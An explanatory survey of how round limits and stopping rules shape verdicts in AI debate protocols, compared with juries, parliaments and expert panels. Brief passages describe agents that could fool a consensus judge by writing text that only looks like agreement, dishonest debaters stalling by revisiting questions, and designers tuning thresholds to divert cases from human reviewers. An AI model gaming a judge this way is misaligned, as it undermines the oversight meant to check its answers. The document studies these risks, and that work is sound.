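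A rule that stops at the first sign of agreement can also stop too early. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested this on single models by checking their current answers at intervals as they reasoned. The answers were right 50.5% of the time when the models were stopped as soon as three checks in a row gave the same confident answer, and 90.7% of the time when the same models finished reasoning. Agreement at the end was a good sign, but a stopping rule has to be applied before it is clear whether the answer will change again.

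Quick agreement between separate agents may be more trustworthy than slower agreement. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that ended after one round were right about 82% of the time, while longer ones were right 46.4% of the time. Harder questions probably take longer to settle, so the gap doesn't show that extra rounds cause mistakes.

### Acting only when one answer remains

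Wang and colleagues propose replacing agreement with conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one a chosen percentage of the time. It works in four steps:

1. The agents debate and each gives a probability for every option. The system averages them.
2. On calibration questions with known answers, the system finds a cut-off such that the right answer's average probability was at least that high in about 95% of cases.
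3. On a new question, the system keeps every option above the cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

For example, if the cut-off were 10% and the average probabilities were 70%, 15%, 12% and 3%, three options would remain and the question would go to a person. The real cut-offs varied greatly between subjects. After the last round, the cut-off was 26% in maths but 0.3% in law, where almost seven of the ten options remained on average.

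Of the 586 questions that the agents ended up getting unanimously wrong, the method flagged 81.9% by leaving more than one option. It also flagged 31.9% of the questions they got unanimously right.

| Subject | Accuracy when agreement ends the debate | Accuracy when one option remains | Questions the conformal method settles itself | Right consensus it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.9% | 90.0% | 6.2% | 95.9% |
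| Health | 84.8% | 93.0% | 34.2% | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 82.6% | 95.5% | 52.6% | 41.1% |
| Maths | 94.9% | 94.6% | 98.2% | 0.6% |

The accuracy figures cover only questions settled before the last round. The conformal method is more accurate mainly because it declines to answer hard questions, and in law it declines nearly all of them. Simple cut-offs on the group's confidence caught about 80% of the cases where the group agreed on a wrong answer, so the conformal method's main advantages are its guarantee and the list of remaining options it gives the reviewer.

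That guarantee covers only a round chosen in advance. Stopping at the first round that leaves one option gives the system four chances to reach a single option, and Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee for that version. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that coverage can still hold with early stopping if the rule depends only on the question and the sampled answers, not on the correct answer. The proof applies to repeated sampling from an agent and requires the calibration cases to follow the same stopping rule.

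The same team has also published a rule that allows for checks after every round. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the user first declares the largest acceptable chance of acting on a wrong answer. After each round, the system finds the calibration debates that were most similar at that point and checks how often the group was right in them. It subtracts safety margins from that rate and acts only if the result is high enough. If that doesn't happen within four rounds, a person decides.

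On one large set of knowledge questions, this system acted on 71.1% of cases and was right in 93.9% of those. Stopping on agreement settled 94.5% of cases, with 84.5% accuracy. The formal guarantee was much weaker. The declared error budget allowed wrong actions on up to 38% of all questions, while the group's answer after four rounds was wrong on only about 16%. The guarantee also assumes that debates with similar confidence levels are about equally reliable.

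### A trained moderator and drafts that stop changing

In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide after each round whether the debate should continue. When it stops the debate, it gives the final answer. Training rewarded the moderator for stopping if at least one debater had the right answer, for continuing if none did, and for giving a correct final answer. The debaters were two copies of a small Llama model, and each debate could last at most five rounds.

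The researchers then tested the moderator's two jobs separately. In one version, the moderator only chose when to stop, and a majority vote decided the answer. In another, the debate always lasted three rounds, and the moderator only gave the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the four larger tests.

| Version | School maths | Harder maths | Yes-or-no reasoning | General knowledge |
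|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no moderator | 79.0 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| Moderator only stops the debate | 79.4 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Moderator only gives the answer | 81.8 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Moderator does both | 83.8 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

Learned stopping by itself changed accuracy by less than two points. Most of the gain came from having one model both decide when to stop and pick the answer. Across all five tests, there were 185 cases before training in which the moderator gave a wrong answer after a debater had already given the right one, and 45 after training.

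This combination also gives the most power to whoever trains the moderator. An outsider can read a threshold of 2.94 but can't tell from a trained model's internal numbers when it will stop. Training also requires questions with known answers, so for disputed questions someone has to decide which answers earn the reward.

Semantic early stopping is much easier to inspect. In the revision loops that Shrivastava studied, a program turns each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how much the list differs from the previous draft's. The loop ends after two consecutive changes smaller than 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera of plants, the changes were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft instead of the sixth.

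Across 60 questions, stopping once the writer's answer no longer changed cut the text processed by 38% with no detectable loss of quality. A version that also asked a judge to score every draft required more than twice as much processing as running all six rounds, and its answers were no better. None of the signals available during the loop identified the best draft. A wrong answer can be as stable as a right one, so stopping under this rule does not show that the answer is correct.

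### Where the control goes

Someone has to choose the settings in all of these methods. In the worked example of Wald's test, raising the tolerated error rates from 5% to 20% lowers the threshold to 1.39, so two "agree" scores are enough instead of five. The designer could also keep the error rates at 5% and change the scoring model. If calibration suggests that the judge says "agree" 90% of the time under real consensus and 30% otherwise, each "agree" adds 1.10 and three are enough. Calibration questions that are easier than the real ones could produce figures like these. A report that gave only "5% error rates" would be the same under either scoring model.

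The conformal method has similar settings. When the target is lowered from 95% to 90%, the system settles 72.4% of health questions without a person, up from 34.2%. Both targets are defensible, so a designer who expects the agents to favour a certain answer could choose the lower one and keep human reviewers out of more cases.

Morandi identifies the judge as the test's single point of failure. A judge that sees consensus too readily ends exchanges early, and an agent could exploit this by writing text that looks like agreement. He hasn't tested the method against agents that try this.

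A stopping rule is harder to exploit if it depends on the precision of the result and not its direction. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute built for testing models. The rule ends repeated testing once the range of plausible scores is narrower than a set width, such as five percentage points. Testing continues longer when a model almost always fails, to avoid missing a rare but dangerous success.

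To check the precision rule, Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full and recorded when the rule would have stopped them. It would have cut 57–97% of the trials, and the scores at that point differed from the full results by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. These were repeated trials of a model on fixed questions. Debate rounds build on each other, so the rule wouldn't carry over directly.

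### Committing before the case is known

The simplest safeguard is for the designer to commit to the round limit, the speaking order, the judge and how to treat cases that reach the limit before seeing the case. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows one way to make this commitment checkable. Before producing any data, the researchers computed a digital fingerprint of the file containing their evaluation rules. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so an automatic check rejects the edit.

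Writing a stopping rule in advance doesn't prevent a designer from running the case privately first and then committing to whichever rule gave the desired verdict. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, along with the judge's prompt and version. However, it is hard to verify that researchers have disclosed this honestly.

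Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can test the procedure on that model beforehand. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where any positive finding had to be false, such as estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI.

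When a combination produced a false finding on one model, the next model failed to reproduce it in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. In a live test, run after the team had registered its own plan, the next model failed to reproduce 6 of 7 false findings. The rate was still at least 60% when the researchers imitated someone choosing the most promising combination. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

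Some of this protection may come simply from rerunning the analysis. On the second task, a result counted as a false finding if the model gave the desired answer for at least 53% of about 100 items when the true share was half. Random guesses would reach that level about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of such findings would disappear on an independent rerun. The study varied prompts and settings, and no one has run the same test on round limits.

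Committing early also leaves in place the bias of a short limit towards claims with short arguments.

### Reporting every round

A designer could also publish the verdict after each round. In the six-fact example from feature debate, the report would give "yes" after one round and "no" after two and three, so readers could see that the round limit decides the case. Shrivastava's method shows how to do this fairly. He generated each sequence of drafts once, up to the maximum, and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so random variation between runs couldn't affect the comparison.

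The verdict after the second round of a five-round debate may differ from the verdict of a two-round debate, because debaters who know they have five rounds may save arguments for later. A judge who has already given a verdict may also stick to it, but a designer can avoid this by giving each partial transcript to a fresh copy of the judge. Round-by-round verdicts can't reveal the influence of speaking order, and detecting that requires the order-reversal test that Kovařík and Carey derived. Researchers have used round-by-round verdicts to study stopping rules, but the idea that publishing them would restrain a designer is supported only by argument.

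### A random end point

If a debate can end at random after any turn, no debater knows which turn is the last. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debates that end with a fixed probability after each argument. If that probability is 25%, a debate lasts four arguments on average, and a false claim that the opponent could easily refute goes unanswered only a quarter of the time. When the last speaker is known in advance, such a claim in the final turn always goes unanswered.

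When a debate ends at random, its length still affects the verdict, which leaves the result to luck. If the debate has a 25% chance of ending after each round, the true claim that needs four rounds to prove reaches the fourth round only 42% of the time. It loses 44% of the time and ties 14% of the time. The designer can still favour one side by choosing the probability, and someone has to make sure that nobody can repeat the random draw.

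*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), a theoretical study of legislatures, suggests that uncertainty about when deliberation will end can reduce the proposer's control. In its model, one person makes every proposal and the others vote. If deliberation may end at random after any round but is very likely to continue each time, the proposer does no better than with a single round of proposals, and may do worse. If the deadline becomes known during deliberations, the paper's results for fixed deadlines apply again.

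Experiments with AI systems have tested the idea only in games about cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), some models cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, which they knew was the last. Hiding which round is last could prevent this, but only in models that consider how long the game may last. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when told the chance of the game continuing than when told when it would end, but smaller models behaved the same either way. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that mentioned a 75% chance of the game ending but kept trying to build trust anyway. None of these experiments involved a judge or measured verdicts.

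### Letting someone else extend the exchange

The last safeguard gives a person with no stake in the verdict the right to ask for more rounds. Brocas and Carrillo's model supports it, because the designer has to keep providing evidence when someone else can easily reopen the inquiry. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge decided when to stop. The AI debaters were told only that the judge would eventually end the debate, so they also didn't know which turn would be their last. The study didn't compare these debates with ones that a designer could end, so it can't show how much the judge's power reduced the designer's control.

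*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic stopping rules for a debate between two different models. The debate ends when they agree, reach the maximum number of rounds, or get stuck repeating or swapping their answers. If they haven't agreed, the system brings in more agents for a weighted vote. Some have read a summary of the debate, and a smaller number answer without seeing any of it. On graduate-level science questions, the system scored 54.0%, compared with 51.0% for the best of three rival systems.

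The agents who haven't seen the debate are valuable because earlier speakers can't have influenced them. But the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed to the score, and the same designer chose them, set the weights and decided when to call them in.

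## How do human groups decide when to stop deliberating?

Juries, parliaments and panels of experts also need stopping rules, and whoever writes or applies those rules can steer the result. In most of these groups, though, the participants have some of the power to end or extend the discussion.

### Juries that cannot agree

An American criminal jury normally has no round limit. The jurors talk until they all agree or until they tell the judge that they can't. The judge then decides whether to send them back and what to tell them first.

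American lawyers call this extra instruction an Allen charge, after an 1896 Supreme Court case, or a "dynamite charge" in its stronger forms. The Ninth Circuit's *Deadlocked Jury*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western United States, is mild. It asks jurors to re-examine their views without giving up an honest belief just to reach a verdict, and tells them there is no hurry. The Massachusetts version is more forceful. It tells jurors that it is "desirable that the case be decided" and that no future jury is likely to be more competent, according to CBS News' *How long could the Lindsay Clancy jury remain deadlocked?*

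Two Massachusetts murder trials in 2024 show how much the outcome can depend on when the judge ends deliberation. In one, the jury reported three times that it was deadlocked, but the judge had it continue, and it convicted the defendant after 32 hours of deliberation. In the other, the judge declared a mistrial at the jury's third report, after 27 hours, and a new jury acquitted the defendant a year later.

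Massachusetts limits a judge's power to keep a jury deliberating. After two deadlocks, the judge needs the jurors' consent to send them out again (Hurley 2026, *Lindsay Clancy trial*). But the judge decides whether they have deliberated thoroughly enough for a report of deadlock to count.

Appeals courts pay most attention to what the judge knew. A judge who learns that eleven jurors want to convict and one doesn't can guess which verdict more discussion will produce. In the Ninth Circuit, an Allen charge is therefore automatically coercive if the judge gives it after asking how the jurors are split. That court reversed one conviction because a lone holdout knew that the judge knew who she was. It also found reversible error where a judge asked a deadlocked jury why it was stuck and then let the lawyers argue again, which amounts to adding a round after seeing how the debate was going.

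A quick verdict after an Allen charge isn't enough to overturn a conviction. The Justice Department (1987) described a case in which jurors resumed deliberating at 12:10 p.m. after the charge, the foreperson resigned shortly afterwards, and the jury returned a guilty verdict at 1:45 p.m. The appeals court upheld the conviction.

Judges in New South Wales have less freedom to press jurors to agree. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales' *Prospect of disagreement* cites a case in which the judge broke the rules by mentioning the time and cost of trials and arguably implying that jurors who disagreed were failing in their duty.

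Courts in England and Wales deal with jury deadlock by lowering the number of votes needed. Under *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* (2020), a court may invite a majority verdict of at least ten votes out of twelve once the jury has deliberated for at least two hours. A jury split ten to two therefore cannot return a verdict after 90 minutes but can convict or acquit half an hour later, even if nobody has changed their mind.

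The number of votes needed also affects the discussion. In an American experiment published in 1983, Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed 69 mock juries the same filmed murder trial and required twelve, ten or eight votes out of twelve for a verdict. Juries that needed all twelve took nearly twice as long as those that needed eight. Jurors in small minorities participated less when the majority could win without them.

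### Legislatures that limit debate

Parliaments usually let the majority end debate. Pelletier, in *Governing by Time Allocation*, traces how this developed in Canada's House of Commons. In 1956 the government forced a pipeline bill through in less than fifteen days by using closure, a motion that ends debate, at every stage. The anger that followed led the House to adopt a milder method, time allocation, in which a motion gives a bill a fixed number of hours or days.

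One form of time allocation needs the agreement of all parties, another needs the agreement of most of them, and a third lets the government act alone. The opposition objected to the third form in 1969, so the government used closure to end debate on it and won the vote by 142 to 84.

By August 2021 Canada's House of Commons had passed 331 time-allocation motions, 302 of them without the agreement of any other party. Only 13 passed under minority governments, and nearly half (157) passed under the majority governments of 2011–2015 and 2015–2019. The House passed only 18 in the 1980s under a government with 210 seats, so a bigger majority doesn't mean more limits on debate.

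These figures show who uses time limits, but not whether any bill would have failed after a longer debate. A government with a majority can usually win the vote anyway, and probably gains most from giving opponents less time to win over the government's own members or stir up the public. Limits also affect individual members. Giannetti and Pedrazzani's *Rules and Speeches* found that the floor rules in Italy's Chamber of Deputies between 2001 and 2006 affected how parties divided speaking time among their members.

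A side that can outlast the other has a similar advantage. *The Roots of Executive Power* (Kousser and Phillips, 2007) treats state budget talks in the United States as a staring match between the governor and the legislature. Both lose from a late budget, but part-time legislators lose more because they have to get back to their other jobs.

In their model, the two sides take turns proposing how to split a dollar, which stands for whatever they disagree about. Each round of delay shrinks what a side's share is worth to it. If both sides value a dollar in the next round at 95 cents now, the legislature, which proposes first, gets 51 cents. If only the legislature's value drops to 80 cents, its share falls to 21 cents. The legislature can work out that it would lose by waiting, so it gives in at once.

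Kousser and Phillips compared governors' budget proposals with the budgets that states passed for fiscal years 1988 to 2004. In states with part-time "citizen" legislatures, the size of the final budget followed the governor's proposal almost one for one. In states with full-time, well-paid legislatures, the proposal's effect was about half as large.

### Votes that go round in a circle

How many times a group votes can decide the winner even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three councillors are deciding what to build.

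| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Library | Pool | Park |
| B | Pool | Park | Library |
| C | Park | Library | Pool |

The current plan is a pool, and the chair puts one alternative at a time against the winner of the last vote. In the first vote, the library beats the pool with votes from A and C. In the second, the park beats the library with votes from B and C. In the third, the pool beats the park with votes from A and B. The council therefore builds a library if the meeting ends after one vote, a park if it ends after two, and a pool if it ends after three.

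The chair can even lead the council to a plan that all three councillors like less than the full-size pool it started with. Suppose there is also a plan for a smaller pool at the same price, which all three rank just below the full-size pool. If the chair offers the smaller pool in the third vote, it beats the park, since A and B prefer any pool to a park.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when options differ in more than one respect, such as how much to spend and who pays, a series of majority votes can usually lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that every voter likes less than some alternative. Chung and Duggan (2019) write in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* that whoever controls the agenda can obtain any outcome by choosing the right sequence of votes.

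Real voters are harder to steer. If the councillors know there will be exactly two votes, with the park coming second, A can see that a library would lose to the park, so A votes for the pool in the first round and the pool wins both votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller found that even when voters don't look ahead, it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

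In their own theory, which covers discussion rather than voting, Chung and Duggan treat each argument as a ranking of the possible positions. In one kind of discussion, the group moves to a new position whenever an argument ranks it above the current one, and it may cycle through the same positions forever. In another, the group may reuse an argument only to adopt a position that the argument ranks higher than the one the group last adopted because of it. This kind of discussion always ends, but the final position depends on the order in which people raise positions and arguments.

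If two debaters with opposite aims can foresee every reply and the set of arguments is fixed, their debate always ends at the same compromise, whatever the starting position. For example, if five arguments favour tax rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, a debate between someone who wants the lowest rate and someone who wants the highest ends at 20%. Someone who can add two more arguments for high rates moves the compromise to 30%.

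### Expert panels and experiments on discussion length

Delphi panels are closer to AI protocols. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s to collect expert judgement without letting senior or talkative people dominate. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser sends back a summary of the group's responses, often with reasons, and the experts revise their own answers. The panel ends after a fixed number of rounds or once the answers settle.

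Both stopping rules leave the organiser some control over the outcome. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that a dam will need replacing within 20 years, and its median estimate over four rounds is 40%, 52%, 58% and 60%. A government that acts at 55% would replace the dam after a three-round panel but not after a two-round one. If the panel instead stops once the median moves by less than a set margin, the organiser could easily defend a margin of 15 points, which ends the panel after the second round at 52%, or 10 points, which ends it after the third at 58%.

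Groups can also settle on inaccurate answers. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their estimates over five rounds. Some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer and some saw none. Those who saw others' estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's average didn't become more accurate.

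Talking can work better than seeing other people's estimates. In a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues, a live crowd of 5,180 people answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The groups discussed the questions separately, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the rest. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the questions, so they don't show how long a group should talk.

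A deadline changes when people settle as well as how long they talk. In laboratory bargaining games with a fixed time limit, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found in 1988 that many agreements came in the last few seconds. One explanation is that each side expects to be in a stronger position at the deadline, so neither gives way before it. Shortening such a negotiation might therefore do little harm, because much of the time passes without an agreement.

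A tighter deadline can make a group take longer on average and decide more accurately, according to the model in *Time to Decide* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2011). The group's members all want the same thing, but they have to find information, which takes effort, as well as share it. When the deadline is far away, members who know nothing leave the work to others, and when it is close, members who have found something keep quiet so that the others go on looking. No experiment described here tests this prediction.

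### When the participants choose the end

*A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models two jurors who must agree on a verdict and who lose something with every round of delay. Each has noticed different things in the evidence. They take turns saying "convict" or "acquit", and the trial ends when one agrees with the other.

Suppose two jurors start out thinking guilt and innocence are equally likely. One juror's evidence alone would make guilt 80% likely, and the other's alone would make it 30% likely. If they could combine their evidence perfectly, the odds of guilt would be 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. But neither juror can put everything they have noticed into one number, so they show how strong their evidence is by how long they hold out. A juror with weak evidence gives up early because they would rather not prolong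 the discussion. If a judge cut the jurors off after one reply each, each would know which way the other leaned but have only a rough idea of how strongly.

This is why, in the model, a fixed cut-off makes the outcome worse on average if the jurors are unbiased and equally patient. If their interests conflict, a deadline that forces early agreement generally helps, because much of the delay comes from each side trying to outlast the other.

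Some bias can also be useful. Jurors who lean slightly in opposite directions reach the right verdict more often than unbiased ones, because they argue for longer. A juror may keep arguing for a verdict they would no longer choose if deciding alone, since they can concede later. But very biased or very patient jurors may concede while still believing that the verdict is wrong.

In *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, Hafer and Landa (2015) ask whether a group should debate once before a series of votes or be free to debate before each one. In their example, a legislature will choose between tax rates of 18% and 38%, and then between the winner and 25%. Libby wants a high rate and Rich wants a low one. One argument, about how the tax would affect firms that oppose trade unions, has not yet been made, and nobody knows whether it will move the voters toward a higher or a lower rate.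 Without it, the voters prefer 38% to 18%, and 25% to either.

If there is only one debate, both speakers keep quiet. Each prefers a guaranteed 25% to a gamble between 18% and 38%, so the legislature chooses 25% without hearing the argument.

If they can debate before each vote, Rich no longer benefits from staying silent. If nobody raises the argument, 38% wins the first vote. Libby can then raise it before the second vote with nothing to lose, because her worst result is still 25%. Rich expects this, so he raises it before the first vote, hoping to turn the voters against high taxes. The second debate is then unnecessary because the voters have already heard everything.

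Hafer and Landa prove that with more than two options, only the right to debate before every vote guarantees this, whatever the options and the order of the votes. Similarly, Brocas and Carrillo's judge can reopen the inquiry but never has to. Hafer and Landa's result depends on speakers who can look several steps ahead.

### People who respond to a model's drafts

Some AI systems now run part of a human discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one called the Habermas Machine in 2024, with small groups who disagreed about questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has five stages:

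1. Each person writes their opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings.
3. The participants rank the leading drafts, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each person writes a criticism of the winning draft. The system produces revised versions, and the participants rank those.
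5. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. They also preferred the revised statements to the first ones.

The number of rounds affected whose views the statement reflected. Before the criticisms, the system weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them. Afterwards, it tended to give minority opinions extra weight. An organiser could therefore favour the majority by dropping the criticism round and saying that this saved time, or favour the minority by keeping it.

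The participants have real influence because they write the opinions, rank the drafts and can reject the revision. But the designer decides the number of rounds, which drafts people see and how the system counts the rankings. The participants can't ask for a second round of criticism.

### What people can do that models cannot

The table compares who holds the power to end or prolong the exchange.

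| Setting | Who can end it | Who can prolong it |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts criminal jury | The jurors by agreeing, or the judge by declaring a mistrial | Any juror by refusing to agree, or the judge within limits |
| Canadian House of Commons | The majority | The opposition, until the majority acts |
| US Senate | Three fifths of all senators | Just over two fifths of senators |
| Delphi panel | The organiser | The organiser |
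| Habermas Machine | The designer | The designer |
| AI debate with a fixed limit | The designer | Nobody, once it has started |

A juror who thinks the discussion is ending too soon can refuse to agree. A defendant can appeal if the judge pressured the jury, and prosecutors can retry the case after a mistrial. Canadian MPs couldn't stop the pipeline bill in 1956, but their protests helped change the rules. All these people also have a reason to object, because they live with the result.

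A model in a debate with a fixed round limit can use its last turn to ask for another round, but the request has no effect unless the designer has written a program that acts on it or has asked someone to read it. Training that rewards a model for winning gives it an incentive to win the verdict, but not to make sure the debate is long enough for the verdict to be right. Designers can give models some control over when a debate ends. Irving and colleagues, for example, proposed letting the losing debater decide when to resign.

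People's powers also come from rules that someone wrote, so the contrast with models is only partial. Two jurors can block a verdict in Massachusetts, but not in England once the court agrees to accept a majority of ten. A Delphi expert has hardly more control over the number of rounds than a model does, although the expert can drop out or complain publicly.

The right to prolong a discussion can also do harm. Ending debate in the US Senate takes the votes of three fifths of the whole chamber, so a minority can stop a bill that most senators support from reaching a vote. In *Cloturing Deliberation*, Anesi and Safronov (2020) model a committee that meets for a fixed number of rounds and votes before each one on whether to end the discussion. If the last round passes without a final vote, nothing changes.

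Suppose a reform has a 60% chance of being good, and a committee passes it only if it thinks the chance is above 50%. If the reform is good, each round of discussion has a 30% chance of proving it. If no proof appears, the committee's belief falls to 51% after one round and 42% after two, so the reform passes if the vote comes after one round and fails after two.

If proof does appear, members who dislike even a good reform may refuse to end the discussion until time runs out. Everyone would be better off rejecting the reform at once, because the result would be the same without the wasted rounds. But the opponents can't trust the other members to vote down a reform that they now know is good. Obstruction also becomes easier to sustain as the deadline approaches, because fewer rounds are left.

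Anesi and Safronov find that letting more groups of members end the discussion makes obstruction less likely. However, rule changes meant to shorten debate can lengthen it, because they change how long members are willing to wait for more evidence.

An AI protocol that let either side ask for more rounds would have similar problems. In the physics debates at OpenAI, dishonest debaters already wasted rounds by returning to the same question. Models don't get tired or have other jobs to go back to, so a losing debater could keep asking for more rounds unless each request carried a penalty. The designer would have to set that penalty, and a high one would discourage an honest debater who needed more time.

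## Do human judges and AI judges respond differently to the same debate?

Human and AI judges can respond differently to the same debate, but not in a consistent direction. In a 2026 study, debate helped people more than it helped most AI judges, while in a 2025 study AI judges did at least as well as people. Both studies fixed the number of rounds at three, so they can't show whether a round limit gives a designer more control over one kind of judge than the other.

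### What the same debates did to people and to models

Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on their debates about little-known technical topics. They analysed responses from 507 people across five versions of the experiment and more than 75,000 judgements from AI models. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate and chose again.

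The researchers also recorded each person's beliefs about the wider topic. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, for example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable one is more likely to believe the false side. About half the participants started with a wrong belief of this kind.

Ninety-two people answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant. Sixteen of them changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, more than it did after a debate.

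A final accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The two groups ended only nine points apart, which could happen by chance in groups this small. The direction in which people changed their answers is better evidence that debate helped. If they had guessed after reading, about half of the 38 who started with the right answer would have lost it, but only four did.

The AI models already knew many of the answers, so the researchers ran a second version in which the prompt gave each judge a belief about the topic, true half the time and false the other half. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

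| Judge | Own knowledge, before | Own knowledge, after | Belief from prompt, before | Belief from prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4* | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 51.3 |
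| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 43.8* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5* | 44.2 | 39.8 |

Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly when it relied on its own knowledge. The three small open-source models at the bottom of the table never gained significantly, and their losses came mainly from debates in which they read the false side first. Reading order made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which did no better after a debate than after a consultancy.

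### Other explanations for the difference

Some of the models had little room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before the debate, so it could gain only about seven points. Measured by the percentage drop in error rate, debate helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 at least as much as it helped people. Gemini's error rate fell by 43% and GPT-5.2's by 37%, compared with 28% for people, although Gemini's gain could be due to chance. The small models had more room to improve, since they started at 68–74% accuracy, but they got worse.

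The five larger models also ended far ahead of people, with 79–96% accuracy. Someone who only wanted the right answer to these questions would do better to ask one of these models than to show a debate to a person. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the models' training data probably included the relevant facts. In Khan and colleagues' debates about science-fiction stories, neither human nor AI judges could read the story, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both, which fits this explanation.

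A belief assigned by a prompt also differs from one a person holds. The prompt told the model to respond from its assigned belief throughout, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model may have treated this as an instruction to play a part. Models chose the specific statement that matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. People were probably easier to persuade because the researchers had deliberately picked unfamiliar topics.

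The effect was clearest among judges who started with a false belief. Human judges in this group improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. GPT-5.2 judges fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, so the debate pushed them further towards the belief in the prompt. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judges improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the prompt doesn't affect every model in the same way.

People with stronger beliefs gained less from debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, less than half the gain in the 2026 study.

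AI judges reached 69.8% on the same task, almost matching human judges. When the prompt gave them a persona that included views on COVID-19, they reached 78.5%. But in the 2026 study, models given beliefs in a prompt mostly ended near or below the human level. How researchers imitate a human judge therefore seems to matter as much as which model they use.

Published tests of longer debates between AI systems have mostly used AI judges. To find out whether a round limit affects human judges differently, researchers could show both kinds of judge the same debates, stopped after one, two and three rounds, and count how often each kind's verdicts change.

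### When judges discuss the debate with each other

In another version of the 2026 experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four. A coordinator ended each discussion after 3–10 minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, six people changed to the right answer and seven changed to the wrong one. The discussion also raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

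With only 13 changes of mind, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't compare shorter and longer discussions, so it doesn't show whether the coordinator's choice of when to stop affected any verdict.

Voting without discussion did about as well. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. With independent votes, the designer also has no discussion to cut short or prolong.

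Panels of three or seven AI judges had a fixed limit of three rounds. The judges shared their main points in the first round, replied to each other in the second, and gave their final verdicts in the third. The researchers prompted a bare majority of each panel to hold either a true or a false belief.

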